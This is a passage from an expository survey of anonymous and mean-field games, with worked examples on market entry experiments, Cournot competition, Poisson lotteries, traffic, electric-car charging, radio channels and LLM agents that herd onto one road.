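Very patient players cause a similar problem in stationary models. If differences between distributions never grow, the possible gain is still of order 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many players. Yardim and his colleagues give examples in which the differences can grow and the gain falls no faster than N^(−log₂(1/γ)), where γ is the weight players give to the next period relative to this one. With γ = 0.9, halving this lower bound takes about 96 times as many players.

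Mean-field games can also be hard to solve. Yardim and colleagues prove that even finding a stable distribution for a fixed strategy can be PPAD-complete. Finding a finite-horizon equilibrium can be PPAD-complete too, even when the population affects only rewards. Efficient algorithms exist under extra assumptions, for example when crowding lowers rewards and does not affect how states change.

In continuous time, Lam and Mészáros prove that equilibria of the finite game converge to that of the mean-field game as the number of players, N, grows. Each player observes only their own state but may care about both where others are and how they move. The proof relies on a convexity condition that also makes the equilibrium unique. Suppose that d numbers describe a player's state, all players start from the same distribution, and extreme starting positions are rare enough. Then the mean squared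 gap between a player's path in the two games is at most of order N^(−1/2) when d is below four. When d is above four, the bound is N^(−2/d), because a sample of players covers a high-dimensional space thinly. Halving the bound on the root-mean-square gap takes 16 times as many players when d is below four and 1,024 times as many when d = 10.

### Players who are only roughly alike

Most of these results assume that all players have the same payoffs and the same chances of moving between states, which is rarely true of real firms or people. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that small differences between players have a limited effect on such results. They replace the original game with an averaged one. For each player, they average over every way of rearranging her opponents, and then average over the players.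 Suppose nine cars share a road with a lorry that slows traffic as much as two cars. The averaged game has ten identical vehicles, each counting as 1.1 cars.

Let α be the largest difference between any player's transition probabilities and the averaged ones, and β the largest difference in rewards. If all N players use an equilibrium strategy of the averaged game, none of them can gain more than an amount of order 1/√N + α + β by switching strategies in the original game, provided it lasts a fixed number of periods. This bound requires each player's influence on any other to be of order 1/N. In one simulation, a disease spread among 1,000 agents who differed in how easily they caught it and how much they disliked isolation. A single strategy shared by all agents quickly came close to equilibrium, while a method that learned a separate strategy for each agent had trouble converging.

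Adding players does not remove the errors due to α and β. The error from rewards grows in proportion to the number of periods. The error from transitions grows faster, and exponentially if L is above 1, because a small mistake about where players go affects every later period.

If players differ too much for one average to describe them, we can sort them into groups of similar players. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (Cont and Hu, 2025) gives the example of firms that choose how much to produce and how much raw material to order. The firms differ in five cost coefficients, which Cont and Hu replace with the averages for each group. With more groups, the firms within each group are more alike, but each group has fewer members, so its distribution is less predictable.

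To see the trade-off, suppose there are 10,000 firms and only one cost differs between them, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose also that three continuous numbers describe each firm's stock, output and orders. The error bound for K equal groups then has one term of order (K/10,000)^(1/3) for chance variation and another of order 0.29/K for differences within groups. The table sets all constants to 1.

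| Groups | Chance variation | Differences within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.22 |

In very large populations, chance variation hardly matters. For a given number of groups, choosing the best grouping is then close to K-means clustering, a standard method that sorts points into groups around their averages.

Cont and Hu bound the average gain from deviating, not each player's gain. If the average is 0.01, as many as one firm in ten could still gain 0.1. This guarantee is weaker than Yardim and He's, but it may be enough for a regulator who cares about the industry as a whole.

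### Repeated games and unnoticed deviations

In a repeated game, the same people play the same one-shot game many times, and their actions can depend on what happened before. The threat of future punishment can then support cooperation that would fail in a single round.

Suppose each of n neighbours decides every week whether to spend 1 on a shared garden. Each contribution produces benefits worth 3, divided equally among them all. If everyone contributes, each gains 2 a week. But a contributor gets back only 3/n of her own contribution, so with more than three neighbours nobody would contribute if they met only once. If everyone sees the exact number of contributions each week, they can agree to contribute until one is missing and then stop for good. Someone who shirks saves at most 1 and loses 2 in every later week, so she will contribute if she values next week at least a third as much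 as this week. This works for any number of neighbours, and nobody needs to know who shirked, so anonymity alone does not prevent cooperation.

With a continuum of neighbours, one person's contribution does not change the total, so a shirker triggers no punishment and everyone shirks. The outcomes of the finite game and the continuum game therefore differ, however large the finite group is. In 1995, David Levine and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that such differences disappear if players observe one another's actions with some noise, provided the noise does not fade too quickly as the group grows.

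Suppose each contribution has a 5% chance of going astray. In a large group, some will be missing most weeks, so the neighbours have to tolerate a certain number of missing contributions before they stop contributing. A shirker makes a difference only if her missing contribution takes the total over that limit.

| Neighbours | Most that one shirker can add to the chance of stopping |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60 percentage points |
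| 100 | 17 points |
| 1,000 | 5.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 points |

Suppose the neighbours value next week at 0.9 times this week. Cooperation gives each of them 1.85 a week on average, so future cooperation is worth at most about 16.7 to each. With 1,000 neighbours, a neighbour who shirks loses at most 5.5% of this in expectation, or about 0.92, and gains almost 1, so no limit on missing contributions will make her contribute. Ten neighbours can agree to stop cooperating once two or more contributions are missing in the same week. A neighbour who shirks then loses about 2.7 in expectation and gains only 0.7. But even if everyone contributes, bad luck will end their cooperation after about 12 weeks on average, so they might do better to stop only for a while.

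Edward Green, Hamid Sabourian, and Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky proved more general results of this kind. Yang summarises them as showing that equilibria of large repeated games are nearly myopic, meaning that players act almost as if only the current period mattered. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's version does not require the game to be anonymous.

Cooperation can survive in a large group if the members observe the total exactly, or if they are patient enough, but larger groups require more patience. With a million neighbours and the same noise, each would have to value next week at more than 99.6% of this week. Keeping a record of who contributed is often more practical. The neighbours can then punish a shirker without punishing everyone else, and her chance of being caught no longer depends on the size of the group.

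## Where does economics use these models, and how well do they predict?

Economists use anonymous games to study how many firms enter a market, how much firms produce, and how people behave when they do not know how many others are taking part. In laboratory experiments and a national lottery, equilibrium has predicted the totals fairly well but individual behaviour much less well.

### Entering a market

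Suppose each of n players decides whether to enter a market. Staying out pays a fixed sum v, and entering pays v + r(c − m), where m is the number of entrants, c is the market's capacity and r is positive. Entering therefore pays more only if there are fewer than c entrants. The psychologist Amnon Rapoport began testing this game in the laboratory in 1995.

*The Value of Cheap-Talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions* (Sundali and Seale, 2004) gives an example with 20 players and a market capacity of 8. A player who stays out receives 1, and a player who enters receives 1 + 2(8 − m), where m is the number of entrants.

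| Entrants | Payoff to each entrant | Who would gain by switching? | Total for all 20 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | Players outside | 52 |
| 6 | 5 | Players outside | 44 |
| 7 | 3 | Nobody | 34 |
| 8 | 1 | Nobody | 20 |
| 9 | −1 | Entrants | 2 |

With 7 entrants, an eighth would get 1, the same as she gets by staying out. With 8, an entrant who left would still get 1. The pure equilibria therefore have 7 or 8 entrants. Any 7 or 8 of the 20 players can be the entrants, so there are 203,490 pure equilibria.

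There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which everyone enters with the same probability p. An entrant meets 19p others on average, so her expected payoff is 1 + 2(8 − 1 − 19p). This equals 1, the payoff from staying out, when p = 7/19, or about 37%. The number of entrants averages 7.4, with a standard deviation of 2.2.

The players' total earnings would be highest with only 4 entrants, but the players who stayed out would then want to enter. In the symmetric equilibrium, their expected total is 20, no more than if the market did not exist.

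*Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004) points out that the expected number of entrants lies between c − 1 and c in every equilibrium of this game, pure or mixed. We can therefore predict the total without knowing which equilibrium the players will reach, but we cannot predict who will enter.

### Experiments on entry

In Rapoport's first experiment, the number of entrants closely followed the capacity, but individuals used fixed rules instead of randomising. *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players* (Sundali, Rapoport and Seale, 1995) found the same pattern in groups of 20. Total entry quickly came close to equilibrium, although people's policies differed considerably. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* (Rapoport and others, 1998) found that these differences did not shrink with practice.

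*Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting* (Seale and Olson, 2001) gives figures for three groups of 20 people. Each group played 100 rounds with the payoffs of the example above. Before each round the experimenters announced the capacity, an odd number from 1 to 19, and each capacity came up ten times. After each round the players learned how many had entered. The last column of the table averages the three groups.

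| Capacity | Entrants in pure equilibria | Average in the symmetric equilibrium | Average in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 6 or 7 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 9 | 8 or 9 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| 13 | 12 or 13 | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| 17 | 16 or 17 | 16.8 | 16.5 |
| 19 | 18 or 19 | 18.9 | 18.2 |

Slightly too many people entered the small markets, but the totals were close to equilibrium. For some capacities, the totals also varied about as much as predicted. At a capacity of 7, the standard deviation of the number of entrants was between 2.0 and 2.6 in the three groups, compared with 2.1 in the symmetric equilibrium. Someone who saw only these totals might conclude that everyone was randomising as predicted.

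The individual records rule this out. In another group of 20, who knew the capacity only to within two, one person never entered in 100 rounds and another entered 75 times. If the person who never entered had been using the equilibrium mixture, she would have had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of staying out all ten times the expected capacity was 18.

In two further groups, entering cost between 1 and 5, with four players at each cost. When the capacity is 19, the 16 players with the lowest costs enter in the most efficient equilibrium. The two groups averaged 15.8 and 16.4 entrants, very close to that total, but the entrants were often not the players with the lowest costs. Over the whole experiment, players with the lowest cost should have entered 680 times but did so only 370 times, while players with the highest cost should never have entered but did so 204 times.

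Letting players announce their intentions before each round did not bring the number of entrants noticeably closer to equilibrium either, or closer to the smaller number that would have earned the group most. Sundali and Seale tested this with four groups of 20. In two of the groups, there was no penalty for breaking one's word, and 40% of the players who said they would enter stayed out. In the other two, players who broke their word paid a penalty, and 98% of those who said they would enter did so.

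Totals are harder to predict when a market needs a minimum number of entrants. In one of Seale and Olson's groups, entrants paid a penalty unless at least ten people entered. Everyone staying out is then always an equilibrium, since a lone entrant would pay the penalty. With a capacity of 14, the group averaged 13 entrants, which is also an equilibrium. With a capacity of 13, 12 or 13 entrants would again have been an equilibrium, but ten people entered the first time, eight the second and four the third, and by the fifth time nobody did. Equilibrium alone cannot predict which of the two outcomes a group will reach. In some other experiments, where payoffs did not fall steadily with each entrant, even the totals failed to converge.

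### What totals reveal about individuals

Many kinds of individual behaviour produce about the same total. With a capacity of 8, about seven people may enter because everyone enters with probability 7/19, or because the same seven always enter. The average is also about seven (7.2) if five people always enter, five never enter, and the other ten each enter with probability 2/9.

Totals can also approach equilibrium without anyone playing an equilibrium strategy. Some entrants leave if too many people enter and profits suffer, and others notice the opportunity and enter if there are too few. This requires only that enough people respond to profits, no matter who they are. If a model predicts totals well, that is therefore evidence that players respond to incentives, but not that they randomise in the predicted way.

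The same problem arises outside market entry, in contests where players compete to be closest to a target, which Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) study in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe there is a 70% chance of rain, and the one with the closest forecast wins a prize, with ties broken at random. If 70 of them say rain is certain and 30 say it is impossible, each has a 1% chance of winning, while someone who honestly said 70% would never win. In a symmetric equilibrium, each forecaster instead chooses one of the two extremes at random. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, as the number of players n grows, pure and symmetric mixed equilibria approach the same distribution of choices, with an error of order 1/n. An observer therefore could not tell from the shares of forecasts in a large contest whether the forecasters were randomising.

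To distinguish between these explanations, we need to follow the same people for long enough. Duffy and Hopkins gave groups of six players the same capacity, 2.1, for 100 rounds. In a pure equilibrium, two players always enter and four always stay out. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters with probability 0.22. Two standard models of learning predict that some players will eventually always enter and the rest will always stay out. The mixed equilibrium is unstable because small differences between the players grow, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

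Nine groups played, three under each of three conditions. In the first condition, players learned only their own payoffs. In the second, they knew the payoff rule and learned how many people had entered. In the third, they also learned who had entered. In two of the three groups with this full information, the players sorted themselves perfectly, with the same two people entering in each of the last 46 rounds in one group and the last 15 in the other. Groups that saw only the number of entrants were still some way from a pure equilibrium at the end.

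This is surprising, because only the number of entrants affects payoffs, and both learning models predict that names make no difference. But names help a player predict who is likely to enter next, so people may use one another's identities to coordinate even in an anonymous game. Most earlier experiments gave players little chance to do this, because the capacity kept changing or the sessions were short.

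### Competing in quantities

In Cournot competition, a firm cares how much its rivals produce in total, but not which of them produces it. In models that place firms around a circle, by contrast, each firm responds only to its neighbours' prices.

Suppose again that the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40 to make. If a firm's rivals produce Y units in total, the firm earns q(60 − Y − q) from producing q units. This is largest when 2q = 60 − Y. If there are n identical firms and all produce the same amount, Y = (n − 1)q, so

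q = 60/(n + 1), and the price is 40 + 60/(n + 1).

| Firms | Output of each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 900 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 400 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 19 | 3 | 43 | 9 |
| 59 | 1 | 41 | 1 |

The price falls towards cost because each firm has less reason to hold back output. An extra unit lowers the price by 1 on every unit the firm already sells, so a firm selling 30 units loses 30 times as much on them as a firm selling one. In a continuum of firms, no firm affects the price, so the price equals cost.

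However, firms will not keep entering if entry is expensive. Suppose each firm has to pay 90 to set up. With five firms, each earns 100 before this cost, but with six, each would earn only 73, so the sixth stays out and the price remains at 50. In a market with 100 times as many customers, 62 firms would enter and the price would be just below 41. Free entry therefore makes perfect competition a good approximation only when set-up costs are small relative to the market.

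These calculations treat all firms as identical. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (2019), a handbook chapter, also covers models that treat only the marginal entrants as identical and let the major firms differ.

If firms have different costs, the game is still anonymous but no longer symmetric. A firm's best output is now the price minus its own unit cost, so cheaper firms produce more. Adding up the outputs of n active firms gives

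price = (100 + sum of their unit costs)/(n + 1).

The price therefore depends on the active firms' average cost, but not on how costs differ between them. Two firms with costs of 30 and 50 charge 60, as would two firms with costs of 40. But the lower-cost firm makes 30 units and a profit of 900, while the other makes 10 units and a profit of 100. An economist who observed only the price and total output could not tell this market from one with two equal firms.

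Adding firms also changes which of them produce. With three firms at each cost, the three low-cost firms bring the price down to 47.5, so the high-cost firms produce nothing. As more low-cost firms enter, the price falls towards the lowest cost, 30, rather than the average cost, 40.

### When nobody knows how many are playing

Firms and voters often do not know how many others face the same decision. In the late 1990s, Roger Myerson developed Poisson games, which model this uncertainty by drawing the number of players at random from a Poisson distribution. If there are n players on average, the probability of exactly m players is e⁻ⁿnᵐ/m!.

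*Learning by Imitation in Games* (Mohlin, Östling and Wang, 2014) describes a useful property of games in which the number of players has a Poisson distribution with mean n. The numbers of players choosing different actions are independent, and if each player chooses action k with probability pₖ, the number who choose it has a Poisson distribution with mean npₖ. In a fixed group of 20, the numbers are not independent, because if 15 people choose one action, at most five can choose another.

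The second property, environmental equivalence, is that a player sees the same distribution of other players as an outsider sees of all players. With an average of 20 players, an outsider expects 20, and someone in the game expects 20 others besides herself. To see why, note that a person is more likely to find herself in a large game than in a small one. Being in the game makes a total of m players m/n times as likely as it was before. Multiplying the Poisson probability by m/n gives

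e⁻ⁿnᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)!,

which is the original probability of m − 1 players. The number of others therefore has the original distribution. On average, being in the game raises her estimate of the total by exactly one, and leaving herself out of the count lowers it by one again.

When players are uncertain about who is present, the model must also treat players of the same type alike. An equilibrium such as "players 1 to 7 enter and the rest stay out" requires a list of players that everyone knows. Without one, a player's strategy can depend only on what she knows about herself, which is her type. Two players of the same type may still choose differently, but others cannot tell which of them is present, so they can respond only to the type's average behaviour. If people had recognisable roles, the model would have to include those roles as separate types.

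This makes the entry game much simpler. If there are 20 players on average and each enters with probability p, an entrant expects to meet 20p others. With a capacity of 8, she is indifferent when 20p = 7, so p is 7/20 instead of 7/19. The pure equilibria disappear, because nobody can assign the places in the market to particular people.

### A lottery for the lowest unique number

In January 2007 the Swedish gambling company Svenska Spel launched a daily lottery in which players picked a whole number. The winner was whoever picked the lowest number that nobody else picked. An employee, Stefan Molin, had invented it after taking a course in game theory. *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (2011), by Robert Östling, Joseph Tao-yi Wang and others, compares 49 days of play, with an average of 53,783 bets a day, with the equilibrium of a Poisson game.

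A bet on number k wins if nobody else picks k and no lower number has exactly one bet. Let fᵢ be the average number of bets on number i. By the first property of Poisson games, the chance of winning with k is

e^(−fₖ) × (1 − f₁e^(−f₁)) × … × (1 − fₖ₋₁e^(−fₖ₋₁)).

In equilibrium every number in use must have the same chance of winning. Setting the chances for k and k + 1 equal gives

e^(fₖ₊₁) = e^(fₖ) − fₖ.

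So each number should attract slightly fewer bets than the one before. e^(fₖ) falls by fₖ from each number to the next until it reaches 1, and the fₖ add up to n, the average number of bets, so e^(f₁) = n + 1. For the Swedish lottery, this gives about 10.9 bets on number 1. The predicted number of bets falls slowly at first, and numbers above about 5,500 should attract almost no bets.

It is very unlikely that any player worked this out. Wang and Östling report in *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games* that in the early rounds people picked very low and very high numbers too often and avoided round ones. Some of the high numbers came from the lottery's own random option, which at first chose evenly between 1 and 15,000. On one day players placed 85 bets on 1234, where equilibrium predicts about 11.

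But the fit improved quickly. In the online appendix to *Testing Game Theory in the Field*, Östling and colleagues measure how much the distribution of bets overlaps with a prediction. They also test a cognitive hierarchy model, in which some players choose at random and others respond to players who think fewer steps ahead.

| Week | Overlap with equilibrium | Overlap with cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
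| 1 | 49% | 63% |
| 3 | 67% | 79% |
| 5 | 70% | 82% |
| 7 | 76% | 82% |

Statistical tests reject the equilibrium in every week, even when the numbers are grouped into blocks of 500. But with tens of thousands of bets a day, the tests detect quite small errors. The cognitive hierarchy model fits better, but Östling and colleagues estimated its two parameters from the same data, while the equilibrium has no parameters to estimate.

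The real lottery also differed from the model in that it paid smaller second and third prizes, and the number of bets varied much more than a Poisson distribution allows. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 53,783 has a standard deviation of about 230, but on the quietest day there were 38,933 bets. This extra variation may not matter much, because Östling and colleagues find that the equilibrium hardly changes if everyone knows the number of players. Even with five players, the probability of choosing each number differs by less than three percentage points between the two versions.

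A smaller laboratory version of the lottery had an average of 26.9 players a round, numbers from 1 to 99 and a prize of $7. It lasted 49 rounds to match the lottery. Play showed similar patterns in both and moved towards equilibrium.

In the laboratory, individual players used 9.65 different numbers on average, close to the equilibrium prediction of 10.9. But they described very different methods. Some stuck to one number for long periods, while others played lucky numbers. None of these methods had a statistically significant effect on earnings. We would expect this if the group as a whole is near equilibrium, because all the numbers in use are then about equally good and nobody has a strong reason to randomise correctly.

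Mohlin and colleagues attribute the fast learning to imitation. Most players never win, so learning only from their own successes would be far too slow. In the model, players favour numbers close to recent winners, without needing to know the equilibrium or even how many people chose each number. In the laboratory, players saw only the winning number and their own payoff, yet moved quickly towards equilibrium. Mohlin and colleagues devised the model after seeing the lottery data, so they also tested it on three new laboratory games, where it again predicted better than equilibrium did.

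### Trading around changes to a stock index

When a stock index replaces some of its companies, funds that track it have to buy shares in the added companies and sell shares in the removed ones on a date that everyone knows in advance. Other traders try to profit by buying first. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2026) models these traders as players in a game over time. Before the announcement, each trader has her own beliefs about which companies will join the index. Every trade moves prices, and the effect fades gradually. A trader sees her own holdings, the average holdings and the current effect on prices, but not what any particular rival holds.

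Since rivals matter only through averages, the number of equations needed to find the equilibrium does not grow with the number of traders. Fiechtner and Blanchet also solve a mean-field version in which each trader is negligible. If n traders with the right average beliefs follow its strategies, their trades differ from those in the exact equilibrium by an amount of order 1/n, and nobody can gain more than an amount of order 1/n² by deviating. Both amounts shrink faster than the 1/√n typical of mean-field games, because the traders' beliefs are fixed and their strategies involve no randomising, which leaves no chance variation to average out. Trading costs are also quadratic, so a trader loses very little by departing slightly from the best strategy.

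In simulations with five stocks, adding more traders reduces price swings around the date of the change. It usually lowers the index funds' costs too, because the traders sell to the funds when the funds need to buy. But if the effect of earlier trades on prices fades very slowly, the funds may pay more than they would without these traders. More disagreement about which companies will join the index leads to more trading, but total holdings and prices don't change if the average belief stays the same. As with the two firms whose costs differed, the differences therefore can't be inferred from the market price.

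Fiechtner and Blanchet do not fit the model to data, but some of its features match what others have observed. In the model, traders sell more of the added shares than they own and buy them back later, which is consistent with a rise in short selling around real index changes. Studies of the S&P 500 also suggest that anticipatory trading has increased. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the extra return on added shares around the announcement fell from 4.94% to 1.02%, while the extra return over the previous 100 trading days rose from 9.60% to 18.68%. However, the rise in returns before the announcement could also be because the index increasingly added companies whose shares had already done well.

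The assumption that every trader is negligible is harder to defend. Bloomberg reported that two teams at the hedge fund Millennium made about $3.7 billion from index changes in June 2026. In the version with finitely many traders, each trader can move prices, but traders differ only in their beliefs and holdings, so it does not describe a market in which one fund has much more capital than the rest.

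## Where does engineering use these models?

Engineers use anonymous games to study roads, electricity grids, radio channels and large groups of software agents, where the outcome for each user depends on how many others use the same resource. In laboratory traffic experiments, people divide between roads in almost exactly the equilibrium proportions. But when all users face the same fixed price or run the same software, they can all crowd onto the same resource. Engineers can often respond by changing the rules, for instance by making prices depend on the number of users.

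### Road traffic

In the simplest route-choice game, the players are drivers with the same start and destination, the strategies are routes, and the counts are the numbers of drivers on each route. The basic prediction, which *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) calls user equilibrium, is that every route in use takes the same time and no unused route is faster.

*Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) reports a test of the equilibrium prediction in twelve sessions. In each session, 18 people chose 200 times between a main road and a side road. With m people on a road, the travel time was 6 + 2m on the main road and 12 + 3m on the side road. In every pure equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 take the side road, and the travel time is 30 on both. On average, 6.02 people took the side road.

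The number of players on the side road kept fluctuating until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9. The symmetric mixed equilibrium predicts 1.98, but it also predicts 7.8 changes of road per round, and players made only about 4.5. As in the market entry experiments, the totals were close to equilibrium although individuals were not randomising as predicted. About 44% of the players tended to change roads after a slow journey. Another 14% tended to change after a fast one, as if they expected others to crowd onto the road that had just been fast. People who changed roads more often earned less.

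Evidence from real roads is less favourable. Zhu and Levinson (*Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, 2015) used GPS to follow residents of Minneapolis–St Paul for 8 to 13 weeks and found that most did not take the shortest path. Tang, Levinson and Cheng cite earlier work in which fewer than 40% of commuters took the shortest path, although 90% took a route within five minutes of it. If drivers care only about travel time, traffic there was therefore at best in approximate equilibrium.

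Tang and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that drivers also care about other things. We can add these to the payoffs, as we did when Cleo disliked road B. But if we allow every driver her own unobserved tastes, almost any pattern of traffic could be an equilibrium, so GPS data alone cannot show whether this explanation is right.

### Charging electric cars

Electric cars are usually parked for much longer than they need to charge, so their owners can choose when to charge them. Other demand for electricity falls overnight, and the cheapest solution is for the cars to make up for this drop, keeping total demand flat.

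*Decentralized Charging Control for Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles* (Ma, Callaway and Hiskens, 2010) models charging as a game between cars. A car's strategy sets its charging rate for each hour so that the battery is full at the end. Each car responds to the average charging rate of all the cars in each hour, rather than to a count of the cars using each strategy, because the price depends on total demand.

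The cars settle their plans before the night begins. The utility broadcasts a forecast ūₜ of the average charging rate in each hour t, and each car replies with the plan that is cheapest for it. If the cars considered only the price, they would all choose the cheap hours, making those hours expensive, and then all move away again. Ma and his co-authors therefore add a penalty of δ(uₜ − ūₜ)² for charging at a rate uₜ that differs from the average. The best plan is then

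uₜ = max{0, ūₜ + (A − pₜ)/(2δ)},

where pₜ is the price implied by the forecast, and the car picks the number A that gives it exactly the energy it needs. It charges faster than the forecast average when the price is below A and slower when the price is above A. The utility averages the replies, broadcasts the result as the new forecast, and repeats this until the plans stop changing.

Ma and colleagues prove that this process converges to a unique equilibrium in a very large population under two conditions. The price must rise with demand, with its steepest slope less than twice its shallowest. The penalty must also satisfy

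(steepest slope)/(2c) ≤ δ ≤ a × (shallowest slope)/c

for some a between 1/2 and 1, where c is the generating capacity per car. In their example, c is 10 kW and the price is 0.15r², where r is demand as a share of capacity and ranges from 0.6 to 1. The slope is therefore between 0.18 and 0.30, so δ must be at least 0.015 and less than 0.018. With δ = 0.015, each round brings the forecast at least 20% closer to equilibrium.

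δ affects how each car responds to a change in the forecast. If the forecast for one hour rises by 1 kW, the penalty pushes each car's rate up by the same amount, but the higher price lowers it by the slope divided by 2cδ. The table shows the net effect when demand is 70% of capacity and A stays the same.

| δ | Change in the cars' next plans | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | +0.3 kW | Converges |
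| 0.007 | −0.5 kW | Converges |
| 0.003 | −2.5 kW | Does not converge |

With δ = 0.003 the cars overreact, and each correction is larger than the last. With δ = 0.007 they overshoot by less each time, so the process converges even though δ is outside the guaranteed range. *Decentralized Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Constrained Deterministic Mean Field Control* (2014) averages each new forecast with earlier ones, a method that always converges when the price rises linearly with demand.

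The simulation used demand on a summer day in the American Midwest and 10 million cars, about 30% of the region's vehicles. When all the cars had 10 kWh batteries, they reached equilibrium in a few rounds, and total demand was flat overnight. When half of them had 20 kWh batteries instead, demand still sloped down at the start of the charging period and up at the end, because some cars charged for less time than others.

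Ma and his co-authors show in the journal version, *Decentralized Charging Control of Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles*, that the equilibrium also minimises the cost of generation when the cars are identical. The three commuters' equilibrium did not minimise total travel time, because their two roads responded differently to traffic. In the charging model, price depends on demand in the same way in every hour, so if two hours have the same price, supplying a little more electricity costs the same in both.

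Many real tariffs instead set cheap hours in advance, regardless of how many cars charge then. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, tested such a tariff on 202 electric cars in Alberta. One group of owners earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging at home in off-peak hours. A second group earned the same at any hour but let software schedule their charging, and a control group got neither the payment nor the scheduling. The researchers treated each set of ten cars as if they shared a transformer, which connects a few homes to the grid.

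The off-peak payment roughly halved charging in peak hours, but many cars then charged at the same time after 10 p.m. Overloading in off-peak hours more than doubled. Compared with the control group, the average maximum demand on a transformer was 24% higher with the payment and 17% lower with scheduling. Owners overrode the schedule less than 1% of the time, although more of them left the experiment, partly because of software problems.

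### Sharing a radio channel

Radio devices that share a channel face a similar problem, because their messages are lost if two of them transmit at once. Suppose ten devices each choose whether to transmit in a short time slot. A message that gets through is worth 1, and each attempt uses battery power worth 0.1. The game is anonymous because a device's payoff depends on its own choice and on whether any others transmit, not on which ones do.

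In the symmetric equilibrium, each device transmits with probability p and is indifferent between transmitting and waiting. This requires (1 − p)⁹ = 0.1, so p is about 0.23. We can compare this equilibrium with taking turns and with the best probability for the devices if they all used the same one.

| Arrangement | Slots that carry a message | Total payoff per slot |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium, p = 0.23 | 23% | 0 |
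| Best shared probability, p = 0.08 | 38% | 0.30 |
| Taking turns | 100% | 0.90 |

In equilibrium, the devices transmit so often that the channel is worth nothing to them. Taking turns is much better, and no device gains by transmitting out of turn, because that only causes a collision. But a rota treats the devices differently, so something has to tell them apart, such as a base station that assigns the slots.

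Choosing where to transmit can be less wasteful. If ten devices choose among ten equally good channels and a message gets through only when its sender is alone, the symmetric equilibrium is to choose at random. Each device then succeeds 39% of the time, which is the best they can do if they all use the same strategy. Taking one channel each is also an equilibrium, and every message would get through, but again the devices need some way to decide who gets which channel.

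### Large groups of software agents

Engineers who study many interacting programs often have a simulator instead of a payoff table. Anonymity keeps the number of cases to simulate manageable. For example, 99 identical drivers choosing among three routes produce 5,050 cases. Each run also gives several estimates of the same payoff, because identical drivers on the same route face the same number of drivers on each route.

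Engineers can reduce computation further by analysing a reduced game with fewer players, but this can change the equilibrium. Suppose 99 commuters choose between two roads. Road A takes 30 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, and road B always takes 25 minutes. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commuter takes road A with probability 0.832. If we replace the commuters with three players who each control 33 cars, the probability falls to 0.75, because each player now has a larger effect on traffic.

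In a better reduction, each of the three players counts herself as one car and each of the other two as 49. This again gives 0.832 and needs only six simulated cases, or 18 with three routes. It is exact here because travel time rises linearly with traffic. If route A jammed suddenly at 60 cars, the reduced game could give a wrong estimate of how often that happens, because it includes cases with 50 and 98 cars on A but none in between.

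Another way to handle a large population is to train one policy for all the agents. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks*, train a neural network that takes a player's label as input and returns that player's strategy. A single network can therefore describe the behaviour of a continuum of different players, and in tests it converged to approximate equilibria.

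*Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) trains a shared planner for N identical agents on records of past behaviour. The planner first makes plans for about √N representative agents (about 32 when N is 1,000), then expands them to all N. The error from treating the population as a continuum is at most of order H²/√N, where H is the number of periods. Keeping this bound the same when the number of periods doubles therefore requires 16 times as many agents.

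The bound assumes that small errors do not grow quickly over time, so it does not cover runaway imbalances like those in Yardim and colleagues' example. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the error did grow roughly with the square of H. Their method achieved the highest returns in most settings, and some of its largest gains came when there were more than 1,000 agents.

A policy may also need to respond to the current distribution of agents, which no single agent can see. In *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, Benjamin and Abate (2024) let each agent estimate this distribution by counting the agents in the places visible to it, and improve the estimate by exchanging information with its neighbours.

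Sharing a policy can go wrong when agents need to split up, as it did for the two self-driving taxis. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gives a more striking example. Fifty agents running the same GPT model chose repeatedly between two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on it, so an even split took 60 minutes.

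When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, journeys averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, about 96% of the agents stayed on the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. Avoiding the recommended road would make sense if others were taking it, but nearly all the agents reacted to the warning by avoiding it.

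Groups of 20 people given the same warning averaged about 62 minutes, as they would have if everyone had chosen a road by tossing a coin. But some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it.

The effect varies between models. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Turning on reasoning in the original GPT model cut the average journey with the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning.

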